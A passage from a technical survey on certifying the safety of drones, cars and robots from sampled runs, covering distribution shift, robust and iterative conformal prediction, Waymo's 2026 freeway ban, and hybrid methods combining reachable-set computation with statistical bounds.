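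*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, sorts data-driven certificates into those with probabilistic guarantees, those that rely on Lipschitz constants and those that exploit structure. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee without using Lipschitz constants or similar prior knowledge. The lower bounds make it hard to get a stronger guarantee for a general black box without such knowledge.

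### Is it worth removing the probability?

Dietrich and colleagues argue that sampling methods should produce probabilistic bounds, because sampling needs few runs and almost no knowledge of the system, and a deterministic claim gives up both advantages. They add that anyone who knows enough to justify a Lipschitz constant can often compute a conventional overapproximation instead. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that safety-critical applications need geometric accuracy because even a rare state can make a safety certificate wrong.

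The two sides agree mathematically, and the choice between them depends on how people will use the result. If real flights follow the sampling distribution and people only need to know how often the drone crashes, the probabilistic bound is a direct answer. A region that the drone enters once in a million flights adds one in a million to the crash rate, however far it lies from the estimate.

Geometric accuracy matters more if the distribution of starts may change. A Hausdorff bound of 5 centimetres holds for every start in the box, even if all flights begin in the one bad corner. If a planner keeps the drone 10 centimetres away from the estimated set, the Hausdorff bound guarantees that this margin is wide enough. The probabilistic bound does not, because it doesn't limit how far the remaining runs go outside the set.

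Dietrich and colleagues have the stronger case on effort for systems like the benchmark quadrotor, because CORA proved the actual claim for every start without the 64 million runs or the trustworthy Lipschitz constant that sample and cover would need. Deriving a deterministic claim from runs is better suited to systems with two or three uncertain variables, or with strong contraction, where engineers can bound how far trajectories spread but have no equations that a set-propagation tool can handle.

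## Choosing the test distribution and checking that it still holds

A bound from sampled runs holds only for the distribution $\mu$ the testers chose, and the runs provide no evidence that future flights will follow it. So $\mu$ is an assumption of the proof, like the equations and the disturbance set $W$ in reachability analysis. The formulas return the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ whether or not $\mu$ is right, so the result can't reveal a mistake in it.

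Conformal prediction is often called "distribution-free" because it can be used without knowing the distribution of the scores. It still requires the next run's score to follow the same distribution as the earlier ones, which the label can obscure.

### Boxes, fitted models and logs

A uniform distribution over a box is the easiest to specify and favours no start over any other, but the failure rate it gives can be far below the rate in use. Suppose the benchmark quadrotor always takes off with each of its six free variables in the middle half of its range. Only one uniform draw in $2^6 = 64$ lands in that region. If all the failures start there, a failure rate of 0.001 in the tests means a rate of 0.064 in use. With twelve free variables the factor is 4,096, and a rate of 0.001 in the tests is compatible with a crash on every real flight.

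What counts as "uniform" also depends on the choice of variable. If testers make wind speed uniform from 0 to 10 m/s, half of the runs have wind above 5 m/s. If they make wind force uniform instead, and force grows with the square of speed, three quarters of the runs have wind above 5 m/s. A uniform distribution over a box also makes the variables independent, although rain and poor visibility usually come together.

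A fitted model of weather or traffic replaces the box with frequencies estimated from data. It is least reliable in the tails, where data are scarce and failures are most likely. For example, a drone might fail in gusts more than four standard deviations above the mean of a fitted normal distribution. If the true standard deviation is 10 percent larger than the fitted one, such gusts are more than four times as common as the model implies. If the drone fails above five standard deviations instead, they are nearly ten times as common. A fitted model also includes only the variables its designers chose, so a traffic model built from speeds and gaps between cars will never generate a lane closed for roadworks.

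Operating logs contain the real mixture of conditions, including correlations that nobody thought to model. They leave out anything that didn't happen during recording. A condition that comes up once in 10,000 trips has a 90 percent chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 trips. Other road users in the log were also reacting to the recording car, and in a replay they repeat the same movements even if the new controller drives differently.

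### How far a small mismatch can move the bound

Let $\nu$ be the law that real use follows, and suppose it is nowhere more than $k$ times as dense as $\mu$. If $F$ is the set of starts and disturbances that lead to failure, then

$$V_{\text{use}} = \int_F \nu(x)\,dx \;\le\; k\int_F \mu(x)\,dx = kV,$$

so a certified $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. Small errors in many variables multiply. If the variables are independent and real use makes some values of each 1.2 times as likely as the tests did, then $k = 1.2^n$.

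| Variables | $k$ | Bound in use if the tests gave 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 8.9 | 0.009 |
| 56 | 27,000 | none |
| 100 | $8 \times 10^7$ | none |

The row with 56 variables stands for the quadrotor's six free start variables plus one gust at each of its 50 updates.

These worst cases arise only if the failures are concentrated where the tests undersample every variable at once. The hypothetical quadrotor that fails from a single corner of its start box is one example. If each of its six variables falls in the top tenth of its range 1.2 times as often in operation as in the tests, its failure probability rises from one in a million to three in a million. If the failures were spread evenly over the box, they would hardly become more common.

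If real use includes a condition that the tests never produced, $k$ is infinite. Suppose that condition makes up 1 percent of use and the system fails in it half the time. This adds 0.005 to a certified failure rate of 0.001, so the system fails about six times as often as the certified rate. More runs from the old distribution don't remove this 0.005, even if they lower the certified rate to $10^{-6}$. The lower bounds in the previous section had a similar weakness in the constant for the lowest sampling density.

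### Waymo's freeway ban

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, a few months after the company published its record of 271 million miles. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit on 11 November and called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

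*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as the public service, so Waymo can't collect new driverless miles on the state's freeways while it is in force. It stays in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo also paused freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had them, out of 13 where the company operates.

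The case shows that a long record implies little about conditions outside it. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, so it includes no freeway closures. It also counts crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, so a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing isn't counted, and no number of miles can bound how often an uncounted failure happens. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, according to Waymo, these incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

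The ban doesn't show that the surface-street record was wrong, or that Waymo's cars crash more often than people do on freeways. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Waymo may have tested closures before the ban, since a condition can be in the test distribution and still be too rare to affect the total. Suppose a car meets a closure on one freeway trip in 100,000 and mishandles half of them. A test of 20,700 trips would then have a 90 percent chance of showing no such failure, but a fleet making a million trips would drive into closed lanes about five times on average. These failures may also cluster, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure.

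### Traffic that reacts to the car

Sometimes the safety argument itself causes the shift. Suppose engineers record how pedestrians move around a cautious car, use conformal prediction to work out a safe distance, and then program the car to keep only that distance. Pedestrians may walk differently around the changed car. If they do, the recorded runs are no longer exchangeable with new ones, and the calibration stops being valid once the engineers use it.

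In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured this effect with simulated cars that start on a circle and drive to roughly opposite points. Each car predicts where the others will go and plans around them. Only one car adds a conformal margin to its predictions in the two-car tests, while all three do in the three-car tests. The standard method calibrates the margin once, on 1,000 recorded runs. In each of four rounds, the iterative method records 250 runs, recalibrates the margin and deploys the new planner. Another version also retrains the predictor in each round.

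| Method | Two cars: predictions outside the region (target 15%) | Two cars: successful trips | Three cars: predictions outside the region (target 10%) | Three cars: successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With two cars, the single calibration gave regions that were much too large, and some trips ended in deadlock. With three cars, the same procedure gave regions that were much too small, so an engineer can't assume that an outdated calibration will be conservative.

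The miss rates in the table also make the methods look slightly better than they are, because they count individual predictions, while the guarantee concerns the worst prediction of a whole trip. The share of trips with at least one miss can't be lower than the share of missed predictions and is probably higher, so even the 7.1 percent miss rate doesn't show that at most 10 percent of trips contain a miss, as guaranteed.

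Binny and Dixit prove that the rounds converge if a change in the traffic leads, through the new margin, to a smaller change in the next round's traffic. That condition is hard to check in practice. In the three-car test, the margins settled after four rounds, but they started to change again when the version without retraining ran for longer.

### A margin for the reaction

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) want a guarantee that holds in every round, not only after convergence. In round $j$, their planner keeps the car clear of a region of radius $r_j$ around the pedestrian's predicted path.

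1. Start with a radius $r_0$ so large that the first plan is safe.
2. Carry out the plan many times and calculate the threshold $q_j$ that the pedestrian's deviation from the prediction rarely exceeds.
3. Before changing the plan, add an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction to the change.
4. Carry out the new plan and repeat.

The allowance depends on how much the plan changes, which depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on the allowance. A single constant resolves this circle. If changing the radius by one metre can shift the pedestrian's path by at most $\kappa$ metres, a shrinking radius must satisfy $r_{j+1} = q_j + \kappa\,(r_j - r_{j+1})$, and therefore

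$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}.$$

In a test with drones, the radius started at 8 metres, the measured threshold was 1.31 metres and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The next radius was therefore $(1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82$ metres, almost three times the measured threshold. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to 1.02 metres.

The car test used 1,000 runs per round and aimed for 90 percent of pedestrians to stay inside the predicted region, a share called coverage. The simulated pedestrian moves away when the car comes near, and the predictor deliberately ignores this. Two methods that calibrated only once kept the region's radius at about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. A method that recalibrated every round but did not allow for the pedestrian's reaction also fell to nearly zero at first, then recovered once the radius had settled. When the method did allow for the reaction,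 the radius settled near 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target throughout.

These pedestrians leave the region by stepping away from the car, which makes a collision less likely, so coverage near zero doesn't mean the car hit nearly everyone. If they instead hurried across in front of a slowing car, the same calibration error could be deadly.

The drone test is weaker evidence for the method because every method tested had a perfect safety record, including those that ignored the other drones' reactions. One drone flew among five others, with 200 calibration runs per round. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the five had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the first drone changed its plan.

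The guarantee depends on a safe first radius and on Lipschitz constants for the car, the pedestrian and the planner. Nobody has an equation for how a pedestrian moves, and a constant estimated from runs may be too low, as the previous section explained. The convergence proof requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3, but $\kappa$ was above that in the drone test. The confidence parameter of 0.05 applies to each round separately, so it adds up over the rounds, as it does over repeated test attempts.

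### What counts as one run

An hour of driving logged ten times a second contains 36,000 time steps, but each step starts where the last one ended, in the same weather and on the same road, so for most purposes the hour is a single run. An analyst who wrongly treated the steps as independent would conclude from one hour without failures that the failure probability per step is below about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, with 95 percent confidence. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber–Physical Systems Under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) avoids this problem by treating each whole trajectory as one draw. The steps within a trajectory can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the trajectories are independent.

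In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) simulated teams of three ground robots and three drones that hold a formation while passing obstacles. Each round of calibration had 300 missions, or 1,800 individual robot records. These records are not independent, because the robots disturb one another's motion and share their position estimates. Cherenson and Panagou therefore reduce each mission to one score per type of robot and count 300 samples rather than 1,800. If nothing had failed, 300 missions would justify a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the failure probability, but not the 0.17 percent that 1,800 independent runs would give.

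The experiment also confirms the feedback problem, in which the margins affect how the robots move. A version that ignored this effect fell below its 90 percent target, and after the first update, fewer of its robots avoided collisions. A version that kept its first calibrated margins did considerably worse.

### A good average with a bad group

Even if real use follows $\mu$ exactly, the bound limits only the average failure probability over all runs. Suppose 1 percent of flights take place at night and the drone crashes on 10 percent of those. Night flights contribute 0.001 to the overall failure probability, so the drone may well pass its test even though a customer who flies only at night has a crash rate of 10 percent.

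One remedy is to certify each group separately, as Cherenson and Panagou do for types of robot. In another of their simulations, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together, and a margin covers the difference between the commanded and actual force. After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin was 0.16 newtons for the light drones and 1.48 newtons for the heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9 percent for the light drones and 96.1 percent for the heavy ones, against a target of 90 percent. A single margin for both types would have been too small for the heavy drones or needlessly large for the light ones.

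Certifying each combination of conditions separately takes many more runs than certifying the average. Twelve yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain or a low battery, give 4,096 combinations. To certify $\varepsilon = 0.001$ in all of them with an overall $\delta$ of 0.05, the testers have to divide $\delta$ by 4,096. Each combination then needs about 11,300 clean runs, or 46 million in total, compared with 2,996 for the average alone. The total grows exponentially with the number of conditions, which certifying only the average avoids.

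### Calibrating for a whole ball of distributions

*Robust conformal prediction* assumes only that the distribution in use is close to the test distribution $\mu$, not that the two are identical. The engineers specify a ball of distributions around $\mu$ and raise the threshold until it is valid for every distribution in the ball.

The adjustment is simplest for *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event. If testing and use differ by at most $\tau$, an event with probability $\alpha - \tau$ in testing has a probability of at most $\alpha$ in use. The engineers therefore calibrate for $\alpha - \tau$, which means taking the score at position

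$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha+\tau) \rceil.$$

Hashemi and colleagues give the same rule as a fraction of the $N$ scores, $(1 + 1/N)(1 - \alpha + \tau)$. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the ordinary threshold is the 95th smallest score. It becomes the 97th for $\tau = 0.02$ and the 99th, the largest, for $\tau = 0.04$. At $\tau = 0.05$ no finite threshold works, because the shift alone could cause all the failures that $\alpha$ allows. Similarly, a certified failure probability of $\varepsilon$ becomes $\varepsilon + \tau$, so claiming a failure probability of 0.001 in use requires a $\tau$ below 0.001.

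A ball defined by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio $\nu/\mu$ over real use, requires a different adjustment. For a radius of 0.01, a 95 percent guarantee in use requires roughly the 97.5 percent quantile of the test scores. The divergence is infinite if real use includes anything that the tests could never produce. A Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius therefore excludes the untested condition that adds 0.005, while a total variation ball with $\tau = 0.01$ includes it.

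*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also describes a ball that combines two kinds of change. Every score may move by up to $s$, and a fraction $\tau$ of the probability may move to any value. With many calibration runs, the threshold is about the $1-\alpha+\tau$ quantile plus $s$.

They tested a version without the $\tau$ part on a simulated car in a two-lane corridor with two other vehicles. Across ten test environments, the other vehicles' destinations shift progressively further sideways. The car first observes the vehicles briefly and measures their average sideways speed. A generative model trained on five of the environments then produces synthetic prediction errors for that speed, which serve as the calibration data.

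The target was 90 percent coverage. A planner with one fixed calibration set often broke the safety limit when it planned the whole trip in advance. Synthetic data without the added margin $s$ still led to some violations. The two versions with the margin kept their coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments, including the five the generative model had not seen. Replanning at every step also prevented many failures, even where coverage was poor, so a good safety record in such a test doesn't prove that the prediction regions are right.

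The synthetic data slow the planner down. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and with 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores the total stayed under 500 milliseconds. The simulated car takes a step every 125 milliseconds, so a real car would need the total to be well under 500 milliseconds.

### Who decides how large the ball is?

The radius of the ball is another input, and if it is too small, the guarantee fails. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the radius without prior knowledge. They estimate it from a few runs in the new environment, or bound it using the generative model's error on such runs. For an environment with no data, they pool runs from the most similar known environments. This works if the new environment resembles them, which is again an assumption about the shift.

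Hashemi and colleagues study the gap between a simulator and the real system, and they require the user to supply $\tau$. In their experiments, they fixed $\tau$, built a shifted system to stand in for the real one, and used 300,000 trajectories to check that the distance was smaller than $\tau$. This is a fair test of the theory but not a practical way to learn $\tau$ for a drone. 300,000 real flights of five seconds each would take 17 days in the air. If none of them failed, the ordinary zero-failure bound would, without the simulator, give $\varepsilon = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ with $\delta = 10^{-9}$.

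This limitation applies beyond their experiment. Suppose engineers make $n$ real runs to find out how far reality is from the simulator. A condition that is missing from the simulator and has probability $p$ in reality will be absent from all $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The runs therefore can't rule out a total variation distance of about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, which is the same as the zero-failure bound for $n$ runs. If the engineers know about the gap only from those runs, adding $\tau$ to a simulated failure probability can't give a better bound than $n$ failure-free real runs would give alone. Simulation helps only if they can justify a further assumption, for example that the simulator and the real system differ only in mass and drag, within known limits.

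### Reweighting and online recalibration

If engineers know how the distribution has changed, they can correct for it by weighting each old run by $\nu/\mu$, as in importance sampling. Suppose real use makes the upper half of each variable's range 1.2 times as likely as in the tests and the lower half 0.8 times as likely. The average squared weight is 1.04 per variable, so $N$ weighted runs give about as much information as $N/1.04^n$ ordinary ones. With 12 variables, the loss is about 40 percent. With 100 variables, 50 old runs give about as much information as one new one. Both losses are far smaller than the worst-case factors $k$ for the same shift, because the weights are known.

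The ratio needed for reweighting is hard to know. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that reweighting methods need additional estimators, and an error in the estimated ratio carries over to the bound. Reweighting also can't provide information about a condition that none of the old runs covered.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need the ratio. It adjusts the threshold during operation, typically raising it after each miss and lowering it after each success. For a target of 10 percent, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the threshold stops drifting when one prediction in ten misses. This holds however the environment changes, but only as a long-run average. Ten misses in a row followed by 90 successes would meet the target, but at ten predictions a second, the car would spend a full second planning around regions that don't contain the pedestrian. The method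 also needs misses in order to adjust, so it suits prediction errors, which are often harmless, but is useless for crashes.

### Signs that the distribution has changed

Operators can monitor several quantities, and some of them give a warning before anything fails.

- **The miss rate of the prediction regions.** Binny and Dixit use the difference between the observed and intended rates as a measure of shift. If the intended rate is 10 percent, 20 or more misses in 100 independent runs have a probability of about 0.2 percent. A rate far below the target is a warning as well, as their two-car test showed.
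- **Conditions outside the tested range.** Rahaman and colleagues measure sideways speed during operation, and suggest traffic density and visibility as other examples. For each such quantity, the safety argument should state the range that the tests covered.
- **The distribution of scores.** If the typical prediction error doubles, something has changed, even if every error is still below the threshold.
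- **Failures that come in clusters.** Several failures at the same place or on the same day suggest that the runs aren't independent, and that there are fewer of them than the calculation assumed.
- **Changes that the operator makes.** New software, a new city or a smaller safety margin can each change the distribution. Engineers know about these in advance, so they can recalibrate before relying on the old bound.
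- **Thresholds that keep moving.** If every recalibration gives a noticeably different margin, the robot and its surroundings are still adapting to each other.

Counting failures is the slowest of these checks. In the earlier example, the untested condition occurs in about 1 percent of runs and causes a failure in half of those, or about one run in 200. An operator who compares each run's conditions with the tested range can therefore expect a warning after about half as many runs, with an even chance that the system doesn't fail the first time the condition appears.

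## Combining computed sets with sampled bounds

Set computation and sampling fail in different places, so researchers have tried three ways of computing reachable sets for the parts of a system that have equations and sampling the rest. Some learn a reachable set and correct it with test runs, others sample only the error of the part that has no equations, and still others learn to predict whole trajectories and sample the prediction error. Each method combines a proof with a statistical bound, and its conclusion is only as strong as that bound.

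### Correcting a learned value function

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability with a neural network $\tilde V(x,t)$. Training needs no solved examples, because the program picks states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. Three cars that must avoid one another, each with two position coordinates and a heading, have a nine-variable state, and a grid with 25 points per dimension would take 30 terabytes. The network that Lin and Bansal use for a single car has about half a million weights.

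The network also supplies a controller, which steers towards higher values of $\tilde V$. As on a grid, simulating that controller exposes mistakes in the value function. Let $J(x)$ be the smallest distance to danger along the run from $x$. If $J(x) \le 0$ although $\tilde V(x,0)$ is positive, the network was too optimistic about $x$. Lin and Bansal therefore raise the level that counts as safe from zero to

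$$c = \max_x \{\, \tilde V(x,0) : J(x) \le 0 \,\}.$$

If the failing start that looked safest had a learned value of 0.12 metres, only starts with a value above 0.12 metres now count as safe. Every one of them really is safe, because the learned controller succeeds from it. This holds however bad the network is, but nobody can compute the maximum over infinitely many starts, so the algorithm estimates it:

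1. Draw $N$ starts uniformly from the states that currently count as safe, beginning with the whole state space, and simulate each.
2. If any run fails, raise $c$ to the highest learned value among the failures and discard every state at or below it.
3. Repeat with fresh starts until all $N$ runs are clean.

With $N \ge (2/\varepsilon)(\ln(1/\delta) + 1)$ runs, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\delta$. Lin and Bansal choose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 10^{-16}$, which gives 75,683 runs per round. The last round tests a set that was fixed beforehand, so the zero-failure bound also applies and requires only about half as many runs. The algorithm usually stops after three or four rounds, and with $\delta$ this small, the repeated attempts barely reduce the overall confidence.

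| Problem | State variables | Share of the learned safe set lost | Failures in a million new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car avoiding a disc | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| One car reaching a disc | 3 | 10% | not reported |
| Rocket landing | 6 | not reported | 5 |
| Three cars avoiding one another | 9 | 26% | 5 |

The failure counts are far below the 1,000 per million that the guarantee permits. The number of runs doesn't depend on dimension, but the three-car problem lost the largest share of its safe set, which suggests that the network fits that problem less well.

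A single correction for the whole state space is also wasteful. Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training one network after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. The correction was 0.37 metres, more than the 0.25-metre radius of the disc the car had to avoid. Most of the errors were near one heading, but the correction removed states at every heading. Sorting the states into ten groups by predicted error and correcting each group separately recovered 35 percent more volume.

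One badly misjudged starting state can have the same effect as early stopping, because the rule discards every state that looks less safe. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) therefore accept some failures among the $N$ runs and compute $\varepsilon$ from the binomial bound. In the three-car problem, this raised the certified safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, an increase of 45 percent. The share of that volume guaranteed to be safe fell from 99.999 to 99.974 percent, which makes the violation bound about 26 times as high. They also prove that split conformal prediction, the version that calibrates on held-out data, reduces to a scenario method, so neither gives a stronger guarantee here.

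Both guarantees apply to initial states drawn uniformly from the safe set, but a car in use doesn't visit states uniformly. A safety filter acts near the edge of the set, and if the remaining bad states are also there, the filter will encounter them at a rate far higher than $\varepsilon$.

Tabbara and colleagues saw a related problem with learned filters in a highway simulation with ten state variables. The ordinary controller failed in 23 of 50 trials. With five separately trained filters, each corrected by conformal prediction, the number of failures ranged from one to eleven. The filter with the largest correction failed most often because it switched to the safe controller so early that this controller often started from states that were rare in its training. A larger correction can therefore make a learned controller less safe. The best filter failed once in 50 trials, which still leaves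 a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 9 percent on its failure rate.

Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, and their method certifies only the network's own controller. The benchmark quadrotor has a fixed controller and start box, so an engineer could get the same kind of bound by testing the closed loop directly, without learning a value function.

### A stand-in for the image controller

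To avoid modelling the camera, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, replace the image controller with small networks that read the true state:

1. Run the real controller in a test facility where the state is known, and train the small network to copy its commands. The training also keeps the network's Lipschitz constant low, which makes the later set computation tighter.
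2. Compute the small network's reachable tube with the tool POLAR.
3. Run both controllers from the same random starts and record, for each start, the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time.
4. Take a conformal threshold from these distances and pad the tube by that amount on all sides.

The stand-in's trajectory lies in the original tube, so if the real trajectory stays within the threshold of it, the real trajectory must lie in the padded tube. A variant instead bounds the difference between the two controllers' commands and adds that bound to the commands during the set computation. The result is usually looser because the tool has to allow for the worst difference at every step.

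The 2023 experiments divided the start sets into thousands of small cells and tested which ones lead to the goal. The table shows the share of truly safe cells that each method verified, using several stand-ins per system. The sampling-only method used the same data but computed no sets.

| System | State variables | Sampling alone | Padded trajectories | Padded commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
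| Mountain car | 2 | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

With padded trajectories, at least 97.9 percent of the verified cells were safe in each system, against a target of 95 percent. Whether a cell was safe was itself estimated from ten simulated runs. When the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating each image, the share of cells verified fell from 79 to 53 percent, but the verified cells were still safe.

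According to the paper's theorem, the padded tube contains the real controller's entire reachable tube with 95 percent probability. The calibration supports only a weaker claim, about the trajectory from one random start, because a 95 percent threshold lets up to one start in twenty exceed it. The threshold also varies with the calibration data. Each region of the start set had 60 runs, so the threshold is the 58th smallest distance. By the Beta distribution for conformal coverage, about one region in nineteen then has a true coverage below 90 percent, or three or four of the pendulum's 64 regions.

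The proof covers the stand-in's reachable tube for every starting state. All the evidence about the camera and the image controller comes from samples, so the guarantee assumes that future starting states and images come from the same distribution as those in the test facility.

### Adding up the failure chances over a flight

Another option is to keep the real controller and bound only the perception error, the difference between the drone's true state and the state its camera system estimates. The set computation then treats this error as a disturbance. The drone takes a new image at every update, and the tube is valid only if the bounds for all these images hold, so a bound for a single image isn't enough.

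Suppose a camera-guided quadrotor makes 50 updates, and at each one the perception error stays within its bound with probability 0.999. The chance that at least one bound fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{some bound fails}) \le 50 \times 0.001 = 0.05.$$

All 50 bounds therefore hold with probability at least 0.95, and when they do, the flight stays inside the computed tube. This *union bound* doesn't require the errors to be independent. If they were, the exact probability would be $0.999^{50} = 0.951$, only slightly higher than the union bound gives.

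The loss occurs when errors cluster. Suppose 3 percent of flights take place in glare, with a large error at every update, and all other flights have small errors. A bound that holds with probability 0.999 at each update can miss only 0.1 percent of errors, so it has to cover the glare errors too. The tool must then propagate glare-sized errors through the entire flight, even though a bound just above the small errors would cover 97 percent of flights from start to finish.

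Calibrating on whole trajectories gives each flight one score, its largest error at any of the 50 updates, and the engineers take the 95 percent threshold of these scores. A flight that scores below the threshold has errors below it at every update, so the engineers don't have to add up the chances of exceeding it at each one. With 999 calibration flights, the per-update method must use the largest of the 999 errors at each update, while the whole-flight method uses the 950th smallest score. The per-update method needs at least 999 flights to produce a finite threshold, and the whole-flight method needs at least 19.

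In whole-flight calibration, the noisiest part of the flight determines the single threshold used for all updates, so methods usually divide each error by its typical size at that time before taking the maximum. The guarantee also holds only on average over flights, so in the glare example the 3 percent that break the bound may all crash.

### Perception bounds that depend on the state

Perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is. A laser scanner on a small racing car, for example, is less accurate near a corner than along a straight wall. In their December 2025 work, Geng and colleagues divide the state space into regions and give each its own error bound. A trajectory's score for a region is the largest error it produces there. A genetic algorithm places the region boundaries using trajectories kept separate from the calibration data.

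The failure chances now add up over regions instead of time steps. In the mountain-car test, a run has 90 steps, and 1,500 trajectories were available for calibration. Dividing a 5 percent failure chance equally among the 90 steps would require at least 1,799 trajectories for a finite threshold. If it is divided equally among seven regions instead, 1,500 trajectories are enough, and the threshold is the 1,491st smallest of the 1,500 scores.

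The tool Verisig then propagates the state set with these bounds. The table below compares this approach with a method that varies the bound over time and also calibrates on whole trajectories. The target coverage is 95 percent for both, and each column shows the version with the smallest sets.

| | Mountain car, by state | Mountain car, by time | Racing car, by state | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
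| State variables | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Time steps | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Total size of the sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verified distance from the walls | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The state-dependent bounds made the mountain car's sets 21 percent smaller, but took more than five times as long. The racing car's sets were only half a percent smaller, though the verified distance from the walls grew by about a centimetre and coverage was higher.

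The computing times show that the analysis still takes a lot of computation after the camera or scanner is removed from the model. CORA needed 33 seconds for the twelve-variable quadrotor with perfect state information, while these systems have only two and four variables. Whenever a set overlaps two regions, the tool has to compute both cases. The racing car's controller causes more splits because it always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of an estimate, so a set that contains both signs has to be split again.

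Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by enclosing similar ones in a common set. A limit of 25 branches reduced the computing time for the racing car to 49 hours, but also reduced the verified distance from the walls to 9 centimetres. With a limit of 100, the tool took 109 hours and verified the full 20.95 centimetres. Clustering at mode switches involves the same trade-off.

If the error bounds hold, the tube is proved to contain the trajectories from every start in the box. The bounds are based on trajectories with the same controller, starts, lighting and sensor. The mountain-car images were blurrier than the perception network's training images, but the calibration and test runs had the same blur, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a change after calibration.

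### Predicting whole trajectories

If no part of the system has known equations, engineers can learn a model from trajectories and bound its error. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) does this with small networks that each predict the state at one time directly from the initial state. No prediction feeds into the next, so errors don't accumulate as they can when a one-step model is applied repeatedly.

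Because the networks are small, a verification tool can enclose their outputs for the entire start set. The remaining task is to add a region that contains the prediction errors. An upright box fits correlated errors poorly. Suppose the errors in two coordinates each reach 10 centimetres in either direction but never differ by more than 1 centimetre. An upright box around them has an area of 400 square centimetres, while a box turned by 45 degrees needs only 40. *Principal component analysis* finds suitable directions for the box from the training errors. To give each new calibration trajectory a single score, Hashemi and colleagues measure its errors along these directions, divide each by the largest value seen in training, and take the maximum over all times and directions.

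| System | State variables | Time steps | Calibration runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Quadcopter visiting goals in sequence | 12 | 4,501 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| Powertrain with three modes | 27 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 95%, with up to 4% distribution shift |

Scoring whole trajectories reduces the number of calibration runs needed at the longest horizon. The experiment in the second row used 20,000 calibration runs, each with 54,012 prediction errors. Dividing a failure chance of 0.01 percent equally among the 4,501 time steps would have taken about 45 million. The experiment trained a network only for every tenth step and interpolated between them. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the calibration includes the interpolated steps, and a poor prediction only makes the added region larger.

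The 99.99 percent is an average over calibration sets, and with 20,000 runs the threshold is one of the two largest scores. To guarantee the same coverage with $\delta = 10^{-9}$, the engineers would need about 207,000 runs and would have to use the largest score as the threshold. For the powertrain, the shift allowance of 4 percentage points means calibrating for 99 percent coverage instead of 95. As in their 2024 work, the "real" system was a simulation, here with 20 percent more noise variance.

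High dimension also causes problems through the start set. The powertrain's start set was too large for the exact enclosure of the networks' outputs, so the tool had to use a looser one. The enclosure is the proved part of the argument, but it applies to the learned networks, and only the sampled errors connect those networks to the system.

### Learning where the states lie

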